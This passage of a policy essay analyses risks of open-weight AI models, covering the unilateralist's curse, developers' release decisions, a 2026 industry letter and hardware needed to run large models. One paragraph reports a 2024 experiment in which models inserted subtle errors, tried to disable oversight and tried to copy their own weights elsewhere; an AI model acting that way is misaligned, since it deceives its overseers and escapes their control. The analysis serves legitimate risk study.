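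This is an argument for waiting, and it gives supporters of open weights little reason for long-term optimism. Alexander would be shocked if they avoided even a small disaster, but he thinks the benefits are large enough that they deserve the chance to try. A ban after the first small disaster would stop later releases but leave existing copies in circulation. His plan therefore works only if neither the model that caused that disaster nor any better model already public can cause a large one.

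Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with part of this in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). He thinks deliberate misuse would probably cause smaller disasters before people lost control altogether, as long as the danger didn't arrive too suddenly. But he doubts that governments would respond seriously before people got hurt, and he cites the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in as support. Alexander cites the same event as an example of the public's readiness to react, so it is weak evidence for either of them.

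### Dickson's four objections

Dickson's 2025 post made four objections to a related view, which he had heard from researchers at Constellation, a research centre he visited in August 2024. He asked them why almost all work on control concerned models inside the leading laboratories. They most often answered that closed models would stay far enough ahead for any loss of control to appear first in a laboratory, which would give the world time to react. As he summarised their position, the laboratories would then stop releasing open models, or somebody would force them to.

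A laboratory might not report the trouble. In the 2025 post, Dickson judged that Anthropic had made the strongest promises of disclosure, but even these covered only summaries for deployed models, not models still in development. He also cited employees' complaints in 2024 as a reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. New laws could weaken this objection. Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced by two members of the US Congress in 2026, as including incident reporting and reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. However, the bill is not yet law, and an American law would be hard to apply to a laboratory in China.

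Even a candid report might not settle anything, because researchers have no agreed threshold for a serious control risk. Dickson pointed to a December 2024 experiment in which researchers gave leading models six tests with an incentive to scheme, meaning to pursue their own goals while hiding them. Some models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another computer. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that showed an ability to scheme, was already open-weight. Researchers still disagreed about how worrying such results were, and senior policymakers showed almost no concern.

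Dickson supported this objection by quoting Shlegeris, who doubted that experts would quickly agree on evidence of misalignment. His doubt came from watching people argue over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and fail to agree even on what it said. The objection is much stronger for loss of control than for misuse. Testers can measure whether a model helps somebody break into a computer network, as AISI does, but it is harder to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well elsewhere.

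Laboratories that kept releasing open models could also undo the restraint of those that stopped. Dickson argued that a single powerful open model creates roughly the same risk as opening every model of that class. He doubted that Meta would stop, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued that open models should be significantly safer because many people can examine them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just released R1, which was close to the best closed models. R1 didn't block any of the 50 harmful prompts that security researchers gave it.

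The formula for P applies to developers as well as holders. If ten developers could each release a dangerous model and each had a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrained would be only 35%. But Dickson overstates the point when he calls the risk roughly the same. If the developer with the best open model stops releasing models, holders must use the next best, which may be months behind. Restraint by the leaders can therefore give defenders more time even when it can't keep every model private.

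Dickson's fourth objection was that governments had no policy ready. SB 1047 contained only modest provisions on open models, yet the computer scientist Andrew Ng and an alliance that included IBM, Meta, Intel and AMD strongly opposed it. Epoch AI estimated at the time that open models were about a year behind closed ones, which Dickson considered too short for governments to negotiate rules that would have to work worldwide. The lag has since shrunk. A newer proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large providers to be able to shut a model down or cut off customers. Mowshowitz notes that it exempts open-weight models because nobody could build such a switch for them.

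None of this counters Kokotajlo's expectation that stronger systems will contain the harm even if somebody publishes a dangerous model. It is a stronger objection to Alexander's hope for six useful months, because the warning from closed models helps only if it reaches somebody who believes it and has the power to act.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other supporters of open weights signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft published on its website. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the letter to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. US officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Two days before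 the letter, Axios had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. OpenAI then signed the letter, as did Google, but Anthropic did not.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They say competition among many developers would lower costs and spread the gains, and customers could keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they think defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and repair more flaws in a model they can examine.

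They also dispute the assumption that closed models are safe. Intruders can steal from a closed developer, customers can misuse its service, and the model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If society relied on a few such developers, each would be a single point of failure.

Keeping weights private reduces the number of holders from perhaps hundreds of thousands to a handful of companies, but each of these companies has much more power, and outsiders can't easily check how careful it is. If one of five developers lost control of a model that nobody else could match, there would be no comparable model to contain it. Here the case for wide access conflicts with the case for stronger defenders. A shrinking lag is good for the signatories, who want many actors to be close together, but bad for Kokotajlo, who needs careful actors to be far ahead of everyone else.

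Alexander states the worry about power more vividly than the companies do. He writes that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, so open weights could be the difference between being "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Dickson shares some of this concern and calls open models one of the few checks on concentrated power in AI. If the shop owner builds her business around a closed service, even a provider that means no harm can raise the price, change what the model will do or close her account, and she may have nowhere else to go.

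Mowshowitz replies that publishing dangerous weights could leave people less free. He expects governments not to tolerate private individuals who can threaten a state, so once such a model was public, they would have to watch its users closely. Everyone would be freer if the model had never been published. The argument applies only to models powerful enough to provoke that reaction, so people who think AI will remain an ordinary tool have little reason to accept it. Mowshowitz suspects that most advocates of open weights hold that view of AI and wishes they would say so.

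He also doubts the signatories' motives. Free models increase demand for the chips, cloud services and software that many of them sell, and signing cost them nothing. Supporters of restrictions face the same accusation. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, thinks that limits on access may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced abilities from sophisticated actors. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

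The comparison with open-source software is a weaker part of the letter. A programmer can read source code, find a flaw and publish a correction, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights in the same way, and people who prefer the old version can keep using it after a correction is published. Mowshowitz adds that developers could let researchers examine a model's weights without publishing them, though this carries some risk of a leak. Such access would preserve much of the benefit to safety research, but the shop owner would still depend on her provider.

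### Anthropic's reply to the letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website. Six months earlier he had published a long essay on the dangers of AI, which Dickson criticised for never mentioning open models. In the statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control.

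His greatest concern is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This is also a fear of concentrated power, but publishing weights has little to do with it, since such a government could train its best model in secret. His second concern is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, but that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

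Amodei disagrees with the signatories about wide access and thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more from it. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. This is the bottom row of the table above, where a short lag does the most harm. The signatories' argument fits software better, because defenders can use the same model to find flaws and can distribute a repair in days.

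Instead of a ban, he proposes tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. These tests should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

The proposal does not specify what would happen to a model that failed the test. A company with a closed model could add filters, restrict access and try again. A developer who wanted to publish weights would have far fewer options, because anyone with the weights can remove most safeguards, although Amodei mentions research on training methods that might help. A strict test could therefore amount to a ban on releasing a dangerous open model. Alexander found the statement ambiguous for a similar reason, since the industry expects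 open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

### What closed services already allow

In 2024, when open models were much weaker, researchers framed this dispute in terms of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst chooses a specific threat, such as fraudulent emails, and asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, and considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against. They concluded that existing research was insufficient to say how much risk open models added. The same year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to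 restrict them for the time being.

That was a reasonable position when the alternative to an open model was often a search engine. Both open and closed models have since become far more capable, so the important comparison is now with closed services. Supporters of open release have a good case on carelessness, because the shop owner can connect a closed model to her bank account and go on holiday as easily as she could with an open one. Open weights add little to the chance that she gives an agent full autonomy, but they remove the provider's ability to stop the agent when something goes wrong. For malicious users, they also remove the filters and the risk that a provider will notice.

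A new release can also add a lot of risk without increasing the number of full grants. Suppose reckless holders already make five full grants a year with older open models, and each grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. The yearly risk is then about 0.05%. If the same holders switch to a stronger model that raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk rises to about 0.5%. If a rival had published an equally strong model a week earlier, the new release would add almost no risk.

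Dickson's objection about the laboratory that keeps releasing therefore gives every developer the excuse that others are doing the same. A numerical example illustrates Tse and colleagues' warning about small additions. If each of ten successive releases raises the chance of catastrophe per full grant by a quarter, no single increase looks dramatic, but after the tenth the chance is more than nine times its starting value.

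The signatories and Amodei have each kept part of the 2024 approach. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict a release. Amodei also wants evidence, but wants developers to gather it before release, while they can still keep the weights private. His version suits harms that testers can reproduce safely, but is less useful for rare events such as a loss of control, which a pre-release test could easily miss.

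Tests also measure a model's abilities at only one moment. A commenter under Dickson's 2025 post pointed to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, developers could cheaply turn it into a model that reasons at length before it answers by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 worked examples, which nobody could have done when it was released. A developer who correctly finds that a model adds no risk on the day of publication can be wrong about the same weights a year later.

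## Whether the unilateralist's curse describes the situation

When several developers each decide alone whether to publish a model, the one that most overrates the benefits is the most likely to go ahead, even if all of them want what is best for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it means a developer can test a model honestly and still be wrong to publish it. The weakest-actor argument is only partly an example of the curse, which is a theory about well-meaning people who make mistakes. It fits the few companies that decide whether to release weights much better than it fits the many holders who decide how much freedom a model gets.

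### Well-meaning people and their mistakes

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, or help somebody build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

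Their model of such cases has N people, any of whom can undertake an initiative alone. The initiative has a true value to the common good, V*, which may be positive or negative and which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each acts if their own estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, a person correctly holds back as long as their error is no larger than −V*, the amount that would make the initiative look worthwhile. That has probability F(−V*), and all N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that somebody acts is therefore:

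P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

This is the earlier formula for at least one full grant, with 1 − F(−V*) in place of p. The curse adds that p comes from honest error.

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so one person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 15.9% of the time.

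| People able to act alone | Chance that somebody wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

The problem arises because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody in the table is selfish, reckless or biased towards action. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The highest of many independent estimates gets further from the truth as the group grows, even though their average gets closer.

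The errors often lead a group like this to undertake a bad initiative, but they rarely make it miss a good one. If V* is +1 and four people can act, the chance that all four wrongly hold back is under 0.1%.

One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many people could have introduced rabbits before him. Austin reportedly thought that a few could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Like a developer who publishes weights, he could not undo his decision.

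*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proves that P rises towards 100% as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds that limit. In that case, nobody will ever make a large enough mistake to go ahead. Such a limit has the same effect as a minimum level of care among holders, and is just as hard to establish for real people.

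### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. People who can act alone for the common good should make themselves less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse across the group.

The simplest way to avoid the curse is to share evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. That may be impossible if people don't know who else could act, or if sharing the evidence is itself the dangerous step, as it is with the HIV discovery. People may also still disagree after a full discussion.

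Somebody who can't consult the others can still correct her own estimate. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than she thinks the item is worth, because she will win only if everybody else thought it was worth less. Likewise, a person who can act alone should ask what the initiative is probably worth if hers is the most favourable estimate in the group. This means acting only when her estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and his co-authors calculated the best threshold, assuming that true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. It is zero for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

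Suppose four people each act only if they estimate an initiative's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. Each would then need an error above 2 to undertake an initiative worth −1, and the chance that at least one of them does so falls from 49.9% to about 9%. An initiative worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time, compared with 99.9% at the lower threshold. Restraint sacrifices little in this model because a good initiative needs only one person to act.

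People can also defer to the group's decision without changing their minds, which the two philosophy papers sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among everyone able to act, or imagine how such a vote would go. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, since one person's errors are as likely to favour caution as action. In a more practical case, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

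### Acting only when it matters

One reply is that the curse applies only to people who don't think about it. A footnote in the 2013 working paper gives an example in which each person sees a green or a red light that indicates whether an initiative is worthwhile, and a green light is right 75% of the time. The paper notes that people do better if they act on a green light only some of the time, and less often in larger groups.

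Suppose any of 15 people can launch an initiative that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a bad one would do as much harm as a good one would do good. Each person gets an independent signal that is right 75% of the time, whether the initiative is good or bad. If everyone whose signal is favorable acts, a bad initiative goes ahead with probability 1 − 0.75^15, or 98.7%.

A more thoughtful person realizes that her decision matters only if nobody else acts. If the others act only when they see green, their inaction means that all 14 saw red, and the chance that her green light is right is about one in 1.6 million. So she should hold back. But if everybody reasons this way, nobody acts whatever light they see, so she learns nothing from the others' inaction and should trust her green light after all.

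The reasoning settles down only when each person acts on a green light with some probability g that makes acting and holding back equally attractive. That happens when

0.75 × (1 − 0.75g)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25g)^14

The left side is proportional to the chance that the initiative is good and the other 14 hold back, and the right side to the chance that it is bad and they hold back. Solving for g gives about 15%. A bad initiative now goes ahead about 43% of the time, and a good one about 82%. As the group grows, these figures approach 42% and 81%.

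Economists have used the same reasoning to study juries, where a member's vote also matters only when it is decisive. Under this reasoning, disaster doesn't become inevitable as the number of people able to act grows. But a 42% chance of a harmful act is a poor result if the act is irreversible, and a majority vote among the 15 would go wrong less than 2% of the time. People who fear a harmful act more than a missed opportunity can reduce the risk by requiring more confidence before acting. If they require at least 70%, the chance of a harmful act in a very large group falls to about 12%, but a good initiative goes ahead only about 31% of the time.

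Bostrom and his co-authors doubted that people could reason this way in practice. People would have to estimate how many others could act, they rarely express the value of a decision as a single number, and they may start with different beliefs about how likely the initiative is to be good. These objections are weaker for a company with a policy team and perhaps a dozen comparable rivals than for a private individual who has just downloaded a model.

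The reply is also an answer to the common excuse that holding back is pointless because a rival will publish an equally strong model anyway. If a rival does publish, the developer's own release makes little difference, so the developer only needs to consider the case in which no rival does. In that case its decision matters a great deal, and its rivals' restraint may be a sign that it has missed something. The sign is less reliable if those rivals keep their weights private because they sell access to their models.

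### Institutions and the historical record

The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he points out that a single city could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, yet it seems very unlikely that one will do so over the world's objections. Countries have learned to settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations, which also make them share information.

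Other institutions can make use of individual optimism. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later stages of development exist to catch the dangers. Markets need entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of these ideas fail, but society gains from the few that succeed.

Armstrong names three areas where the curse still applies strongly: very unlikely but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies. He says future AI belongs to all three. The chemist's optimism in his drug example is harmless because somebody checks the molecule before patients take it, but nobody has to approve model weights between publication and use.

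He also thinks small companies need to worry less than large ones, since regulators can more easily restrict their products afterwards. That doesn't hold for open weights, because a small laboratory's model is as hard to withdraw as a large company's.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that the world needs more people who act alone, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues rejected his advice to wash their hands. According to the post, conformity, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage such people, and a general principle of conformity would discourage them more.

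Bostrom and his co-authors concede much of this. They write that, judged against history, it isn't at all clear that following the principle everywhere would have made things better. In 2013 they called it embarrassing that their argument seemed to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Their 2016 paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

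"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several explanations for why lone actors seem to have done well in the past. People may remember their successes better than their failures. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards a better balance. The working paper adds that history may amount to one large bet on science and innovation that happened to turn out well. If so, a long run of good results is weaker evidence about the next case than it seems.

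The historical objection is strongest for acts that other people could reject or reverse. Hospitals, for example, could try handwashing and give it up if it failed. The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it argues that people already understand the dangers and "unilateral action by altruists is at most a minor factor". If that is right, conformity among altruists would do little to prevent the worst uses of AI. A comment under the post adds that the curse depends on everyone acting for the common good, and that its prediction does not follow if their values differ.

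### Developers who decide whether to publish

The decision to publish weights has most of the features of the unilateralist's curse. Any developer can publish without the others' consent. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that these decisions rest solely on developers' judgement, and *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models. The weights work the same way whoever publishes them, and one release gives everybody access.

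Z.ai and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August 2026. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a report from the following month in which Anthropic argued that the model poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anybody can download and modify it. A vote between the two companies beforehand would have been a tie, but Z.ai could act alone, so its more favourable judgement decided the matter.

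Developers could disagree in this way even if they had no commercial interests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is the best choice under some plausible assumptions. Much depends on how quickly different groups would find a substitute if the developer withheld the model. The paper's starting assumption is that sophisticated attackers would take about 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years, so withholding delays defenders longer. Another developer might reverse the two numbers and conclude that withholding delays attackers longer, and neither developer could easily prove the other wrong.

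Real developers, however, are not altruists. The same paper models a private laboratory as weighing its profit against only a share of the harm its model causes, whereas an altruist would count all of it. The 2013 working paper treats self-interest as a separate case with its own sources of error, since what is good for a company may be bad for the public, and the company may also overestimate its own gain. Self-interest therefore makes the predicted outcome worse if publishing is profitable. It can also discourage publication, because a company that sells access has a commercial reason to conclude that publication is too dangerous.

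Developers' errors aren't fully independent either, because developers use many of the same tests and compare their models with the same rivals. Zhang reports that before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. If 20 developers all made exactly the same error, they would behave like one, and the chance of a harmful release in the earlier example would be 15.9% instead of 96.8%. But nobody in the group would notice the mistake.

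OpenAI recognised part of the problem in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. Its report that year, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, observed that the effect of one publication decision often depends on what others decide. OpenAI had largely failed to find out how far other groups had got in reproducing the model, and it recommended better communication channels between laboratories.

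### Holders who decide what to grant

The shop owner who gives an agent her bank details and goes on holiday wants her shelves full when she gets back. She may accurately estimate what the agent will do for her shop, but she isn't estimating its value to humanity or considering the risk to everyone else. A holder who wants to cause a disaster isn't misjudging the common good either.

Full grants also have no single V*, because the harm a grant can do depends on the holder's money and computing power. The benefits of a grant spread less widely than those of a model release. Once one laboratory publishes a useful model, the public loses little if the others hold back, whereas a shop owner who automates her orders brings no benefit to the shop next door.

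Honest error and bad intent also differ in how likely they make the worst acts. People who act only by mistake are less likely to do something the more harmful it is, because larger mistakes are rarer. Greater harm doesn't deter someone who wants it, or doesn't care about it, in the same way. The table compares honest groups with a million holders, of whom one on average would act however bad the result. The last column counts only this willingness to act, not mistakes.

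| True value of the act (V*) | 20 honest developers | 1,000,000 honest holders | 1,000,000 holders, motive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 96.8% | practically 100% | 63% |
| −2 | 37% | practically 100% | 63% |
| −4 | 0.06% | practically 100% | 63% |
| −6 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 63% |

The exact figures depend on the assumption that people's errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large mistakes extremely rare. Real people may be badly wrong more often. Even so, a large number of honest holders is dangerous enough without malice when the act is moderately harmful, while motive accounts for nearly all of the risk from the most harmful acts.

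The unilateralist's curse describes some holders of open-weight models. A researcher might let a model run unsupervised because she sincerely believes it will speed up the search for a cure, and somebody else might do it because they think AI systems deserve freedom. If many thoughtful people considered the same experiment and nearly all of them rejected it, the one who went ahead would probably be the one who had misjudged it most. But the weakest-actor argument doesn't need such people. It predicts at least one full grant of autonomy, which requires only that holders differ and that enough of them have some chance of making one. Refuting the curse, or showing that rational altruists can escape it, therefore doesn't refute the prediction.

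### Restraint among a few developers and among many holders

Developers are well placed to follow the principle of conformity because they are few, know who the others are, expect to deal with one another again, and can wait for one another's views. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's approach, which is to ask whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and to release in stages. The company says it will choose the most open option that the evidence supports. To allow for the curse, it would also have to ask whether other careful developers read the evidence the same way.

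Some AI companies are already showing restraint. Ding and Anderson reported that by November 2026 Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, while Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models. A month earlier, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, so the companies may have been responding to the government more than to one another's judgement. That would still count as conformity, since deferring to laws and institutions is one way the principle works.

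National laws can't remove the curse by themselves. Bostrom and his co-authors note that if everyone defers to their own government, the country that judges an initiative most favourably will allow it, and the curse reappears between nations. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes a July speech in which President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, and also for security and control. Webster concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance them.

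DeepSeek's policy shows how a developer's own rules can let the curse back in. On 3 December 2026 the company published a summary of how it will manage serious risks, including loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels of review:

- A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model in a given area of risk can go out after the usual safety evaluations.
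- A model that matches or beats the strongest open one, but not the best closed ones, needs further analysis and the approval of an internal committee.
- For a model that matches the best closed ones, DeepSeek must also show an adequate safety margin before it publishes the weights.

Suppose the committee holds back a DeepSeek model in the middle level because of its hacking abilities. If a rival then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to the lowest level and no longer needs the committee's approval. This is reasonable for a single release, because the marginal risk has fallen. But the rule lets the most optimistic developer in the world relax the standard for the others.

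Agreements between developers also raise legal and political problems. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from competition law when they cooperate on security threats. The institute would support this only if the laboratories also agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models passed independent evaluations. This condition reflects a real danger of cooperation. The 2013 working paper warned that conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful, and gave the example of mafia bosses who would do less harm if they couldn't cooperate. A few companies that agreed to keep their best models private might reduce the risk of misuse, but they would also protect their own profits.

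The result of a vote would depend on who took part. Companies that have never intended to publish weights might vote against release for commercial reasons, but leaving them out would favour those that want to publish. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that countries holding a vote could fairly exclude one that plans to go ahead whatever the result. A developer that plans to publish regardless could be excluded on the same grounds. That would make the vote fairer, but the majority would still have no way to stop the release.

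These problems are difficult, but a dozen companies could negotiate over them. A million holders couldn't all negotiate, and most don't know who the others are. Some don't care about the common good, and the principle is meant only for people who do. Even if the model applied to them, the threshold for action would be impractically high. Under its assumptions, the best threshold would be about 1.8 for 20 people and about 4.9 for a million. Hardly anybody would let an agent work alone. That would prevent most dangerous grants of autonomy, but the public would also lose the benefits of the harmless ones.

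Law and custom can still influence the careless. A shop owner might keep an eye on her agent if her insurer required it or if other shopkeepers thought it foolish not to. But partial restraint helps far less among holders than among developers, whose restraint can give defenders time. A campaign that persuaded 99.9% of 100,000 holders never to leave an agent unsupervised would still fail to persuade 100 of them, and in the earlier example 100 reckless holders were enough to make a full grant of autonomy nearly certain.

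## How many holders can run a capable agent

Nobody publishes a count of N, the number of holders able to make a full grant with a given model. Rough evidence suggests tens or hundreds of thousands for a mid-sized open-weight model. For one of the largest models, N is probably much smaller in the months after release, because few people own a computer that can run it. The number of people who can run an equally capable agent can then grow quickly, because each year smaller and cheaper models can do what only the largest could do before.

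### Downloads and holders

Casper and colleagues gave a figure of 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, but a single company can account for thousands of these if its servers fetch the model each time they start. If the average holder downloads the model ten times a month, 3 million downloads represent 300,000 holders. At a hundred downloads each, there would be 30,000 holders, and at a thousand each, 3,000.

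The download count also misses some holders. People copy files from colleagues or other sites, and many prefer compressed versions prepared by others, which Hugging Face lists and counts separately. These versions suit modest hardware, so the original model's count probably undercounts hobbyists more than companies. Adding up every version would be laborious, since the site already had more than 200,000 text-generation models when *Beyond the Binary* appeared in July 2025. A download also doesn't show that anybody ran the model.

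### The memory a large model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the model's weights in fast memory. The weights take up the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits that store each one. Mistral Large 4, the French developer Mistral's largest model, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, that makes 4.2 trillion bits, or 525 gigabytes (GB). An ordinary gaming computer has 16 to 32 GB of main memory and a graphics card with less than 20 GB of its own, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026).

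Anyone can download Mistral's Large 4. Mistral previewed the model through its own service on 6 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

The model uses only about 52 billion of its parameters to process each token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that the model has 128 specialised sub-networks and uses four of them at each step, along with one that every step shares. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but saves little memory, because the next token may need a different four.

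Developers can save memory by storing each parameter less precisely. The table combines figures from Spider's Web, news.at and Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*.

| Version of Mistral Large 4 | Size of the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per parameter | over 1,000 GB | eight data-centre chips in Mistral's examples |
| Official 4-bit version | about 610 GB | four Nvidia B200 or B300 data-centre chips |
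| 2-bit versions by outside developers | about 300 to 380 GB | one Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |
| 1-bit version by outside developers | 233 GB | the same desktop computer, with room to spare |

The official 4-bit version is 85 GB larger than the simple calculation predicts. Such formats also store scaling factors, and developers usually compress some parts of a model less than others.

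A wealthy enthusiast could run the 2-bit versions of Large 4. Staff at Hugging Face confirmed that the model runs on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. Lautier notes that no one has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses at this level of compression. The loss may matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a small mistake early in a long task can spoil everything that follows.

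Running the model at home is also poor value. At 15 tokens a second, the computer would write about 1.3 million tokens a day. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output, so that would be worth less than $3. Most people who only want the model's answers will therefore pay for a service. Those who buy the hardware mostly have a reason to keep the model to themselves. For example, a hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company, and a criminal may not want a company to see what he is doing.

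How many people can run a capable agent also depends on what counts as capable. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. No other open-weight model Mistral compared scored higher. The older gpt-oss-120b is weaker but much easier to run. At 4 bits each, its 120 billion parameters need about 60 GB, which fits in the memory of an expensive laptop.

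### Owners, renters and customers

People who can't afford the hardware can rent it. A renter loads the weights onto a machine in someone else's data centre and decides how to run them, so she is as much a holder as an owner is. If a suitable chip rents for $4 an hour, the four that Mistral recommends would cost $16 an hour. At that rate, $1,000 would pay for about two and a half days, and a month would cost about $11,500.

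Zhang sorts people who might misuse AI into five tiers by how much money they have. The poorest tier has less than $1,000 and the next has up to $50,000. At these assumed prices, someone in the second tier could run Large 4 continuously for about four months. The cost therefore excludes most casual users but not a small business or a determined individual.

Lack of skill excludes more people. Zhang also describes five tiers of technical sophistication. People in the lowest can only type requests into an existing service. Those in the second can set up and run a model themselves, and those in the third can connect it to outside tools and build workflows that continue over many steps without help. Building an agent requires third-tier skills, but installing a published scaffold may require only second-tier skills, so better free software can raise N even if nobody releases a new model.

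A customer who uses a hosted copy doesn't add to N, because the host holds the model and can stop it even if the customer lets it work unsupervised. The shop owner, who would be in Zhang's lowest tier, would almost certainly use a hosted copy if she wanted a strong open-weight model.

Mistral's licence lets people run and modify Large 4, but they need a separate agreement to sell access to it. That could keep the number of hosts small and make them easier to hold to account. But a licence does little against a holder who ignores it. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

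### Servers that anyone can reach

The best direct evidence about people who run models themselves comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, a firm that scans the internet. They looked for computers running Ollama, free software for running open-weight models. Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting, so they could find only computers whose owners had opened Ollama to the internet, deliberately or by mistake.

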